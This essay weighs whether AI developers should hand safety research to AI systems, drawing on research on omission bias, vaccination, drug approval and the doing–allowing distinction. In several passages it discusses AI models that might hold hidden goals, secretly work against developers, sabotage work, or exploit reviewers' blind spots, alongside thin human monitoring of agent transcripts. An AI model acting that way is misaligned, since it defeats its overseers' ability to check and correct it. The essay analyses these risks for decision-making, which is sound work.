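# Omission bias and the doing–allowing distinction in decisions to trust AI with safety

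## The choice between deferring to AI and not deferring

An AI company whose models have become good at safety research has to decide whether to let them take it over, even on problems where its own staff can no longer tell a sound result from a flawed one. People would do the work more slowly, while dangers from outside the company continue, such as a rival's less careful system or terrorists who use AI to help make a weapon. The company could cause serious harm by relying on models that do the work badly or, if its human researchers fall behind, allow serious harm that the models might have prevented.

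Many people judge a harm they cause more severely than an equal harm they let happen. Psychologists who regard this as a mistake call it omission bias. Many moral philosophers defend a related view, the doing–allowing distinction, as a sound principle. Someone who gives extra weight to the harms of relying on AI will sometimes keep people in charge of work that AI would do better. Whether that choice is a mistake or is justified despite the worse results depends on whether the distinction is sound.

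### How far the work has already moved

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on this trend, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. All the work that Anthropic measured had some human involvement. But of the roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' finished work that the company's monitoring flags for a closer look each week, only about 50 reach a human reviewer. Claude also did much of the measuring, with a separate Claude model grading how automated each kind of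 task was.

*Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, by the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), describes where Anthropic and OpenAI expect this to lead. AIs would do most of the research, and people would read the AIs' reports on it.

That would matter less if people could check the results, and for some safety research they can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude-based agents to work on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it and improved it against public benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the best of the agents' methods beat theirs. But these methods could be compared by benchmark score,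 which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose these faults. They distinguished them from problems where a fallible human would have to judge the results.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines those other problems. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish that the next is safe. Someone, human or AI, must eventually estimate the probability that the new model is not secretly working against its developers. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would require putting a powerful model where it could do serious damage and watching what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. They also have to judge the combined strength of many pieces of evidence that share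 assumptions and perhaps come from copies of the same AI. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at such judgments, and that agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here they could go unnoticed until the company deploys a dangerous model.

Not deferring to AI has a downside too. Anthropic argues in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) for automating safety research because it must keep pace as AI begins to build itself. A company that slows only its safety research while it or its rivals keep building stronger models is not being cautious in any useful sense.

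### Deference and two kinds of handoff

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, uses "deference" in a demanding sense. It means having AIs do nearly all the work of building their more capable successors and keeping them aligned (pursuing the aims that people intend), while also managing outside risks and making the strategic decisions. Deference is full when the developer uses and trusts the AIs for everything and would be in trouble if they turned out to be badly misaligned. Both conditions come in degrees, so a company might defer on one hard-to-check task and keep tight control of the rest. Redwood Research expects partial deference to matter well before full deference does.

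The same kind of choice arises on a smaller scale in hospitals and on roads. In this wider sense, deference means letting an AI system do or decide something without being able to check or correct it well enough to prevent serious harm. Non-deference means keeping the task or decision with humans, along with whatever harms follow. These harms are easy to forget, but they have victims too, so non-deference is not a safe default.

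A company that defers to AI usually makes two kinds of handoff at once. A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm if they chose to, and relies on them not to. Someone who gives an AI assistant a bank password so that it can pay approved bills has made a small trust handoff. The owner still decides what to pay, but the assistant could empty the account. A decision handoff lets AI systems make decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves them. A café manager who signs all of a scheduling program's staff rotas without reading them has made a decision handoff. The program decides who works each shift, though it could do little damage.

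The two handoffs also carry different risks. The risk peculiar to a trust handoff is that the AI has hidden goals, which tests of its behaviour may miss. A decision handoff can go badly even with an honest AI, if it has poor judgment or slightly different priorities. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage and still find that unnoticed errors could lead to catastrophe. Ruling out hidden goals would therefore not settle whether to defer.

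### An empirical question and a moral one

Researchers can use experiments and records of past choices to study whether the people who make these decisions count harm from deferring more heavily than equal harm from not deferring, but no experiment can answer whether they should. People easily confuse the two questions because the word "bias" already implies a moral judgment.

Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, define omission bias as a preference for harm caused by omissions over equal or lesser harm caused by acts. This definition describes a pattern of choice, which is a bias only if the difference between act and omission is irrelevant in the case at hand. Omission bias is therefore judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, or choosing inaction for that reason, when the difference is irrelevant.

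An experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, described in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), illustrates this judgment in a simple case. A tennis player, John, knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and plans to recommend a salad dressing that contains it. In one ending, he recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent chooses it just before John can speak, and John says nothing. Ten of 33 subjects judged John worse when he recommended the dressing, none judged him worse when he kept silent, and most saw no difference.

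Baron and Ritov consider those ten people mistaken because favouring omissions keeps people from achieving their goals concerning outcomes. They cannot accuse the ten of breaking a rule the ten themselves accept, since they concede that people may go on favouring omissions when they know they are doing it. The argument about outcomes is a good one against anyone whose only goal is the best outcome, but it has much less force against someone who also cares about what she herself does to others.

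That person can appeal to the doing–allowing distinction, the moral claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. The best-known challenge to it is an example from James Rachels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thinks Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the example misses the point because the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs. Police need less justification to enter a home than a private citizen does, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglar's. Likewise, killing needs a stronger justification than letting die, even though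 the two can be equally bad when unjustified. Quinn's version is more relevant to deference because nobody at the AI company intends harm, as Smith and Jones do, and the company wants to know how large a benefit would justify the risk.

### Three contrasts that come apart

Omission bias favors not acting over acting, which is not quite the same as favoring allowing harm over doing it. A person can do harm by not acting, or act and merely allow it. On Philippa Foot's account, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it, although he has done nothing at all. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor lets a starving child die by telephoning her lawyer to cancel a regular payment. Philosophers dispute both classifications, and their rival accounts of doing and allowing would also classify some AI decisions differently.

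Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present one, whether keeping it takes action or not. It differs from omission bias, the preference for inaction, but the two usually favor the same choice because keeping things as they are usually takes no action. They conflict when an insurance policy lapses unless the holder renews it, because doing nothing brings the change. Ritov and Baron used scenarios of this kind in *Status-quo and omission biases*, and their subjects preferred inaction even when it meant change. Baron and Ritov report that a later study by Schweitzer also found a preference for the status quo, independent of the preference for omissions, so both biases probably exist.

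In a company where people still do all the safety research, deferring to AI means both acting and changing the current arrangement. Once models do a large part of the research, deference continues by default, and somebody has to act to take the work back. A manager with a strong omission bias would resist the handover in the first company and resist reversing it in the second. How the options are described also matters. Redwood Research worries that developers will delay a handoff while they keep training stronger models, because handing off sounds scarier, though training a more powerful AI is just as much an action and may carry much of the same risk.

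### A weight for harm from deferring

A little arithmetic makes "counting more heavily" exact. Let *d* be the expected harm from deferring and *n* the expected harm from not deferring, where expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If both options risk the same catastrophe, its size drops out of the comparison and the two probabilities can stand in for *d* and *n*. Someone who treats the harms equally defers when *d* is less than *n*. Someone else may count a harm from deferring *w* times as heavily as an equal harm from not deferring. That person defers only when

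*w* × *d* < *n*, or equivalently *d* < *n* / *w*.

Suppose that keeping the work with humans carries a 10% chance of catastrophe.

| Weight *w* | Defers only if *d* is below | Choice when *d* is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Defer |
| 2 | 5% | Defer |
| 5 | 2% | Do not defer |

With *d* at 4%, the person in the bottom row accepts a 10% risk to avoid a 4% one, which adds six percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If her weight reflects a bias, she takes on that extra risk for no good reason, whereas a sound principle would require her to accept it in this case.

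Equal treatment, *w* = 1, roughly matches what Redwood Research calls the indifference point, beyond which deferring is the developer's best guess. Redwood warns that deferring at this point could become extremely risky as time runs out. This is because, under the formula, if *n* rises to 40%, a developer with *w* = 1 may defer at any risk below 40%, while one with *w* = 5 still may not defer at a risk above 8%.

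Baron and Ritov considered a rule of the same form, which they called unequal weighting. If acts count more than twice as much as omissions, an act that loses 5 looks worse than an omission that loses 10. Reluctant subjects' choices about hypothetical vaccinations also implied a weight of about 2 on average, though some people would accept no risk from a vaccine at all, which no finite weight can represent. Unequal weighting did poorly as a psychological theory. It predicts a stronger preference for omissions when both outcomes are losses than when both are gains. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who had ended up with the worse of two results, one by switching shares and one by not switching. Forty-two thought the investor who hadn't switched would feel better, but the number was the same for gains and losses. So *w* is best read as a summary of people's choices,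 not as a claim about the mechanism behind them.

There is no single correct *w*, the weight given to harm done relative to harm allowed. A defensible *w* may vary with how the harm comes about and who bears it. Many people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, which implies a weight below 5 in that case. Frances Kamm points out that the bystander is not permitted to divert it from five people onto five others, which implies a weight above 1. Yet most defenders of the doing–allowing distinction also hold that killing one person to save five is normally wrong, which implies a weight above 5 in those cases.

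To infer *w* from someone's behaviour, we also need to know which probabilities they believe. Suppose a safety official is told that *d* is 4% and *n* is 10%, and refuses to defer. If she believes both figures, her weight must be at least 2.5. But if she thinks the safety assessment is overconfident, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give, and puts *d* at 12%, she would refuse even with a weight of 1. Her doubt would be reasonable, since Redwood Research says it is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that deference would go well.

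She may also fear blame. *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a study of parents' decisions about vaccines, linked omission bias to a stronger expectation of being at fault for side effects. The law can create the same incentive. Baron and Ritov note that American drug companies were liable for harm from well-made vaccines but not for harm from failing to make them. A firm in that position has a selfish reason to act as if *w* were above 1, whatever it thinks about the victims. The official may also refuse without considering acts and omissions at all, because of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's judgment even when it performs better than the human alternative.

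Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, found that few respondents mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices, and saw no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays an important part in vaccination decisions. People's stated reasons are weak evidence of what moves them, but any *w* inferred from choices alone could also reflect something other than omission bias. A better test changes one thing at a time. If the official would accept the same 4% risk from a team of human contractors whose work she could not check, she refused because the system was a machine. Her motive was avoiding blame if she would defer once someone else had agreed to take it. Only reluctance that remains after such changes is a candidate for omission bias, and a defender of the doing–allowing distinction may still say that it is not a mistake.

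## A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child

Vaccination lends itself to a test of that kind, because a researcher can state the risk on each side as a number and leave little else to vary. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Each person gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate. (The figures are invented, and far worse than those of any vaccine in routine use.)

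A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people answered well below 9. A parent's limit is the vaccine death rate at which the two harms balance for her, so the weight *w* is 10 divided by her answer. An answer of 9 gives a weight of about 1.1, 5 gives 2, and 1 gives 10. A parent whose limit is 1 would refuse a vaccine that killed 2 children in 10,000, leaving her child with five times the risk of death.

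The weight of 2 comes from the reluctant subjects' average answer, which was about 5. It is the weight of someone with the average limit, not the average of the subjects' weights. For example, two parents with limits of 1 and 9 also average 5, but their weights are 10 and 1.1, which average about 5.6. Parents who would accept no risk at all drop out of any average of weights.

### How reluctant, and how many

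Baron and Ritov returned to the scenario in 1994, this time asking 41 people how likely they would be to vaccinate at each of four death rates from the vaccine. The flu would again kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. The table counts any answer below 50% as a probable refusal.

| Vaccine deaths per 10,000 | Would probably refuse | Weight that refusal implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | above 10 |
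| 5 | 34% | above 2 |
| 9 | 51% | above 1.1 |
| 13 | 76% | above 0.77 |

Half the group would refuse the vaccine when its risk was 9 against the flu's 10, but a slight preference for inaction is enough to explain that, and refusing adds little to the child's risk. The troubling answers come from the fifth of the group who would refuse at 1, when the flu was ten times as deadly as the vaccine. Another 12% would probably vaccinate even at 13, when the vaccine was the more dangerous option. People therefore differed widely. A minority gave far more weight to deaths from the vaccine than to deaths from the flu, many weighted the two about equally, and a few leaned towards vaccinating.

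The same people also rated each decision on a scale from bad to good. In these cases the flu killed 7 in 10,000, and the four vaccine death rates also averaged 7 in 10,000, so an unbiased group should have rated vaccinating and not vaccinating about equally overall. Their overall ratings of the two choices differed by no more than chance could explain.

Also, some people probably did not believe the numbers. In a follow-up with 29 people, Baron and Ritov varied the current death rate from the flu while holding the forecast for the coming year fixed. Sixteen people became more willing to vaccinate when the current rate was higher. Six of them explained that the current rate should count in predicting next year's, although they had already been given the forecast. Scientific American's *Flu Math* suggests that a sensible person may also discount what authorities say, because authorities often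 have a bias towards action, if only to justify their own existence.

One comparison partly avoids this problem. In another version of the 1994 scenario, the vaccine caused no deaths but sometimes failed, so a few vaccinated children died of flu. The death rates were the same as before and the parent still had to act, yet people were clearly more willing to vaccinate. So merely having to act can't explain the reluctance, and people were reacting to the prospect of deaths that the vaccine itself would cause. Someone who distrusts the figures would still have a good reason to prefer the vaccine that only fails, because it can never be worse than the flu, while one with fatal side effects could be if the stated figure is too low.

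### A risk group that nobody can identify

Ritov and Baron also tried a variation that is more relevant to AI. They told subjects that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine and that no available test could identify them. The overall risk stayed the same.

This should make no difference. Suppose a vaccine kills 5 children in 10,000. Every child might run that risk, or one child in 20 might have a hidden vulnerability that carries a 1 in 100 chance of death, while the rest run no risk. One twentieth of 1 in 100 is also 5 in 10,000, so a parent who cannot learn which group her child belongs to faces the same chance of losing the child either way.

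People were nonetheless more reluctant to vaccinate when there was a risk group. Ritov and Baron think they were misapplying the usually sensible habit of finding out whether a child is in a risk group before doing something that might hurt her. Knowing that the group exists is of no use when nobody can find out who is in it. Ritov and Baron ruled out the more obvious explanation, that parents tend to assume their own child is in the group.

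Missing information about the vaccine made people more reluctant to vaccinate, but missing information about who was at risk of dying from the flu had no effect on their reluctance. If people simply disliked making decisions with information missing, one might expect a possible hidden vulnerability to the flu to push them towards the vaccine.

An AI system that may have hidden goals resembles the vaccine with a risk group. Suppose a company believes there is a 5% chance that its model has hidden goals, and an 80% chance that deferring to it would lead to catastrophe if it does. Leaving honest mistakes aside, the risk from deferring is 5% of 80%, or 4%. A second model certainly has no hidden goals but makes enough honest mistakes to produce the same 4% risk. If no available test can reveal hidden goals and the company has to decide now, the two models are equally dangerous. A manager who would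 defer to the error-prone model but not to the possibly disloyal one would be following the parents' pattern.

This is an analogy, not a finding about AI. The subjects were thinking about an imaginary vaccine, and the manager has two excuses that the parents lacked. First, the experimenters told the parents the overall risk, but nobody can tell a company the chance that its model has hidden goals, and a manager may reasonably suspect that 5% is a guess. Second, the company may be able to wait. If a better test for hidden goals could arrive within a year, the missing information becomes useful, and delay has a benefit that it lacked for a parent in the middle of an epidemic. But part of the danger of not deferring is that a rival's model might have hidden goals too. Neither excuse applies to a manager who counts that uncertainty against her own model and ignores it in the rival's, as the parents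 ignored it for the flu.

### Judging a harm and choosing one

The parents in these experiments were choosing what to do, whereas much of the other evidence for omission bias comes from people judging someone else's choice afterward, as in Spranca, Minsk and Baron's story of John and the salad dressing.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated that experiment with 313 Americans online. Each person read only one ending, instead of comparing the endings side by side as in the original, so nobody could notice what the experimenters were varying. When John's scheme worked, people who read that he recommended the dressing rated his immorality at 78 out of 100 on average, and people who read that he kept silent rated it at 64. Across all the endings, the gap was 0.45 standard deviations, compared with the 1.21 that Jamison and colleagues estimated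 for the original. The gap was 0.47 for a second story from the 1991 paper, in which a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or withholds what she saw. The effect therefore looks real but much smaller than it first seemed.

Some of it may also be reasonable. John has the same plan in every version of the story, but people who read that he spoke up thought he intended the result more. That is a fair inference in ordinary life, since someone who says nothing may have been slow or distracted. The side-by-side comparison in the original was meant to show that John's intention was the same throughout, so it is the cleaner test of whether people object to the act itself.

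A person can think that a parent whose child dies from a vaccine is more to blame than one whose child dies of flu, and still vaccinate their own child. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, therefore distinguish how people judge harm from what they prefer to do. They use "omission bias" for a preference for not acting when things may turn out badly, and "action principle of harm" for judging harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by not acting.

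*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average difference between acts and omissions of 0.45 standard deviations (*g* = 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If people's ratings follow a bell curve, a random person judging a harmful act would be harsher than a random person judging a harmful omission about 62% of the time (about 54% to 71% across the interval), where 50% would mean no difference. The effects were stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. There was some sign that studies with null results had gone unpublished, but the overall effect survived most of the corrections for this.

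The weaker result is the relevant one for predicting what decision makers will do. Blame can still affect their choices indirectly, since they may expect others to judge them.

Some experiments on choices find no omission bias. Gärtner and Sandberg (2017), in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, gave people real money to divide with a stranger. In the first choice, a participant could take 90 Danish kroner and leave the stranger 10, or let each of them have 70. One option was already ticked. Some participants had to press a button to confirm it, while others got it by letting a 40-second timer run out. Everyone had enough time and knew how the choice worked, and pressing the button took almost no effort. If people prefer to be selfish passively, more of them should have taken the 90 when they could get it by doing nothing. Gärtner and Sandberg found no significant difference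 in this choice or in two further experiments.

The result counts against the idea that people find it easier to do wrong through inaction. It is weaker evidence about vaccine decisions, because the selfish participant deprives the stranger of the same money in the same way whether she presses a button or waits. A child who dies from a vaccine, unlike one who dies of flu, dies from something the parent had put into her. The vaccine-failure version suggests that this is the difference people care about.

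### Parents who had really decided

Answers to questions about imaginary vaccines matter only if they relate to what parents actually do. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, mailed 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had carried articles for and against the vaccine for pertussis, or whooping cough. The vaccine was controversial at the time because people feared that it caused death or permanent damage in a very few children. The researchers asked whether people had vaccinated their children or planned to, and what they believed about the dangers. They also included questions to test for omission bias.

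WPSU (2015), an American public radio station, described a question from a study of parents in which a flu will kill 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children under 3, and the vaccine will kill 5 of every 10,000 who receive it. Parents had to say whether they would vaccinate their child. Refusing implies that a parent gives a death from the vaccine more than twice the weight of a death from the flu.

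Of the 103 people who replied, 43 had not vaccinated or would not. They were more likely than the rest to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They were also more likely to show omission bias on the test items, even after Asch and colleagues controlled for each person's stated beliefs about the danger.

The second result matters most because it suggests that some parents refuse for a reason other than a mistaken view of the risk, but the evidence for it is weak. Half of the people who received the questionnaire did not answer, and readers of a magazine that had covered the dispute are not typical parents. Stated beliefs are a crude guide to how dangerous someone thinks a vaccine is, so the measure of bias may partly reflect differences in belief. Parents who had already refused a real vaccine also had an obvious motive to refuse a hypothetical one.

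Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, and this held even among parents who prioritised it. Parents with a stronger bias also trusted medical providers less. People who distrust doctors will tend to distrust their figures, so here too the bias is hard to separate from a belief about risk.

### Connolly and Reb's objection

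Connolly and Reb thought this research had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias if it existed. They gave their own questionnaire to 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults. When the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. Someone who counted harm from the vaccine and harm from the disease equally (a weight of 1) would be indifferent at that point, so if anything the participants leaned towards acting.

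In two further experiments, they examined the measures that earlier researchers had used and concluded that these could make it look as if most people opposed vaccination when most did not. Asking for the highest acceptable death rate seems likely to have this effect. It requires a trade-off between small probabilities that few parents ever make, and a person who answers "2" may only mean that the risk should be very low. The 1994 figures also suggest this, since only a third of people would refuse at a death rate of 5 when they considered particular rates one at a time.

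According to Connolly and Reb, the regret people expected to feel if their choice turned out badly did predict their intentions. This expected regret favoured vaccination for some people but not for others.

Regret would explain the choices without settling whether they are mistaken. Consider a parent who refuses a vaccine at 5 in 10,000 because she could not live with having caused her child's death. Let *D* stand for how bad the death is, *A* for her guilt if the vaccine causes it, and *O* for her guilt if the flu does. Refusing is the better choice only if

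5 × (*D* + *A*) > 10 × (*D* + *O*), or equivalently *A* > *D* + 2*O*.

If a vaccine is half as likely to kill a child as the flu it prevents, guilt could justify a parent's refusal only if her guilt after a vaccine death would be worse than the death itself plus twice her guilt after a flu death. Few parents would say that about their own feelings. If fear of regret leads them to refuse anyway, they are making a mistake by their own standards, whether or not psychologists call it omission bias.

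Responsibility for a child may not make people more reluctant to vaccinate. Scientific American reported an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5% chance. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director were all more likely to choose the vaccine than those who played a patient deciding for himself. If guilt towards the child were the main obstacle, we would expect parents to be more hesitant than patients.

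Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new data, and still found omission bias using methods they thought answered the criticisms. They also tested a rival explanation, that people favour whatever is normal in a situation, which is often doing nothing. They found a bias of that sort, but it was too small to account for the omission bias.

But in their reply, Baron and Ritov also reported that some subjects showed the opposite, an action bias, and argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it. This claim is more modest than the claim that people in general are reluctant to vaccinate, and it fits the 1994 figures better. It may still be enough to justify concern about public health, since a disease can spread among the children of a minority.

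They also concluded that the bias depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and much less on whether she acts. So Connolly and Reb had a point when they asked where the omission was. This finding also brings the psychologists' effect closer to the doing–allowing distinction, which isn't simply the difference between moving and keeping still. Some of what the experiments measured is therefore a sensitivity that many philosophers would defend in other cases, and anyone who calls it a bias in vaccination decisions has to show that it is out of place there.

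### One child bears both risks

Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, argues for vaccination from the child's point of view. Suppose that a girl has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease, and that a vaccine would replace it with a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying from side effects. She wants to live, so she would want the person deciding for her to follow a rule that gets her vaccinated. An adult who doesn't vaccinate her because he doesn't want to put anyone at risk by his own act leaves her worse off, and she has reason to wish that he cared less about avoiding such acts. Baron calls this a Golden Rule argument.

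Someone who believes in the doing–allowing distinction can accept all of this. The distinction is most persuasive when one person would be harmed for another's benefit. If a surgeon kills a patient to save five others, the patient can object that he lost his life and gained nothing. The vaccinated girl has no such objection, because vaccination halves her ex ante risk, meaning her chance of being harmed before anyone knows the outcome. Doing harm may need a stronger justification than allowing it, as Quinn held, but a better chance of life for the person who bears the risk is about as strong a justification as there could be. A weight above 1 protects nobody in this case, so "bias" is a fair word for it. The argument is weaker when an action endangers different people from those it would save, as can happen when a company defers to an AI system.

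The best defence of the reluctant parent is that the vaccine kills different children from the ones it saves. If 10,000 children receive the vaccine and it kills 5, nearly all of those 5 would have survived the flu. People seem to have this in mind, because their reluctance fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told them that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway.

An official vaccinating a whole population can't tell in advance which children will die, and the policy improves every child's chances as far as anyone can know. The worry about trading some children's lives for others still has some force there, and Baron reports that people who imagined themselves as policy makers were also reluctant to vaccinate. A parent isn't making that trade, because she is deciding for one child, who might die from either the vaccine or the flu. If she refuses the vaccine,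 her daughter avoids its risk but remains exposed to a risk from the flu that is twice as large.

Some subjects defended their reluctance by saying that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but not, or less so, for a death from the flu. A believer in the doing–allowing distinction might say the same, and it may be true, but it is still an odd reason to give a child for doubling her risk. Many people seem to have agreed once they thought about it. Baron reports that the bias largely disappeared in a study where the experimenter presented the Golden Rule argument. Subjects may have been going along with an argument that the experimenter plainly favoured. But if they were sincere, they were correcting a mistake by their own standards. No one could show the same about the people who judged John harshly for recommending the salad dressing.

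Baron allows one kind of exception, for an adult who minds being killed by a vaccine more than being killed by a disease. She may refuse the vaccine for herself, because forcing it on her would go against her own preference. A one-year-old has no such preference for parents to respect.

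## An official deciding whether to approve a drug

A drug regulator decides for strangers, and may have to defend the decision to legislators, reporters and bereaved families. If she approves a drug, its side effects may kill some people who take it. If she refuses or delays, people it would have saved may die of their disease. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) face this choice with every new medicine.

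Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether the subjects felt accountable for their decisions. People accepted a drug more readily when it did more good and less harm, but they were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. Accountable subjects who faced a new drug with a moderate or high risk were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

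Tetlock and Boettger found that these subjects thought about the problem in more "integratively complex" ways, meaning roughly that they saw several sides of it and tried to weigh them. Having to answer for the decision led people to think harder about it and also made them less willing to decide.

### A drug that is already on sale

Whether a drug is already on sale determines which choice requires the official to act. Suppose a drug would kill 300 people a year and save 1,000 others from dying of a disease.

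| | Drug not yet on sale | Drug already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| The official does nothing | 1,000 die of the disease | 300 die from the drug |
| The official acts | She approves it and 300 die from the drug | She withdraws it and 1,000 die of the disease |

An official who gives four times the weight to deaths caused by her own acts would refuse to approve the drug, since 4 × 300 is more than 1,000. If it were already on sale, she would leave it there, because withdrawing it would count as 4 × 1,000 deaths against 300. Another official might give four times the weight to any death from a drug, no matter who put it on sale. She would refuse to approve the drug, and would withdraw it if it were already on sale.

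In the vaccination experiments, people seemed to react to deaths from the vaccine itself. Tetlock and Boettger's subjects were more tolerant of risk from a drug already on sale, so they cannot have been reacting only to deaths from the drug. They also cared whether their own decision would expose people to it. This could be omission bias or status quo bias, since doing nothing also preserves the status quo in both columns of the table. It could equally be the doing–allowing distinction, and a philosopher who accepts that distinction might defend many of their answers.

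The effect of accountability is harder to defend. Whether the official has to explain her decision makes no difference to how many people die, or to whether she kills them or lets them die. If 4 is the right weight, it is right whether or not anyone asks for her reasons. Perhaps having to answer to others leads people to take a sound principle more seriously. But someone convinced that approval would be wrong can refuse it, and these subjects tended to delay or hand the decision to someone else.

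Tetlock and Boettger think that two processes reinforce each other here. People feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and accountable people also want to avoid blame from whoever bears the losses. Tetlock and Boettger are cautious about calling the result a bias, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can look reasonable in another. An official who wants to protect her career or her agency has a reason to refuse, though not one she could offer to the patients.

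### Why refusing is safer for the official

Doctors can often identify the people a new drug has harmed, and reporters can find out who approved it. When a drug is unavailable, patients die of their disease, as earlier patients did, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA worries too much about approving harmful drugs and too little about failing to approve good ones. They ran a training program for FDA officials and asked why they were reluctant to base decisions on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. Most said they didn't want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that had caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had avoided that disaster, since it never approved thalidomide for morning sickness.

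Viscusi and Zeckhauser use a weight of the same kind as *w*. A patient whose *w* is 1.5 would accept a treatment with a 10% chance of killing her only if it had at least a 15% chance of saving her. They favour a weight of 1, which gives the patient the best chance of staying alive. Zeckhauser and his wife, Sally, faced this choice when she had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors said that a bone marrow transplant killed 4% of patients and that they did not like doing the procedure. When the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Refusing the transplant on those figures would have implied a *w* above 2.5. She had the transplant and recovered.

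In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's simplified model, a drug must pass separate tests of safety and effectiveness, so the FDA rejects one that is too dangerous however many lives it would save. This is stricter than giving harm a fixed weight, which would let a large enough benefit outweigh it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that outsiders cannot readily observe how the agency balances safety and effectiveness in practice, so the criticism that it gives too much weight to harm from drugs rests partly on its reputation for slowness. That reputation is out of date, since the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, after Congress let the agency charge companies fees to help pay for reviews. But a faster review can still apply the same strict tests.

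A survey of 91 American state judges shows blame avoidance more clearly. Viscusi asked them to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two drugs for use in medical scans. The old drug was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, though some scientists thought the risk was zero and others thought it could be as high as 1 in 50,000. Among 3 million patients, the old drug would be expected to kill 30 and the new one 20. Yet 57% of the judges chose the old drug, and most of them said that a known risk meant less legal liability.

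The doing–allowing distinction can't justify that choice. Either way, the company sells a drug that kills some patients, so the judges were not accepting extra deaths to avoid doing harm. They expected courts to be harder on a company that had gambled on an uncertain drug, and they were in a good position to know.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that uncertainty can be a reason to try a drug, provided the decision is reversible. Suppose a patient needs treatment in two periods. The established treatment works half the time. A new one also has an average success rate of half as far as anyone knows, but its true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Staying with the established treatment gives the patient one healthy period on average. Starting with the new treatment, and going back if it fails, gives about 1.08 healthy periods, because a success in the first period is evidence that the new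 treatment is better. An official who delays until she is certain may be giving up the only practical way to find out, since rare side effects often show up only after a drug goes on sale. But the argument assumes that she can withdraw the drug before it does too much harm. It would support a limited trial of AI safety research much better than an irreversible handoff.

### Blame for doing nothing

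Officials sometimes get more blame for failing to act than for acting. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent various terrorist attacks. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame averaged 3.5 for attacks with a hijacked airliner and 2.9 for attacks with a truck bomb, although the students thought truck bombs were more likely. Across students, blame for an attack barely correlated with how likely they thought it was.

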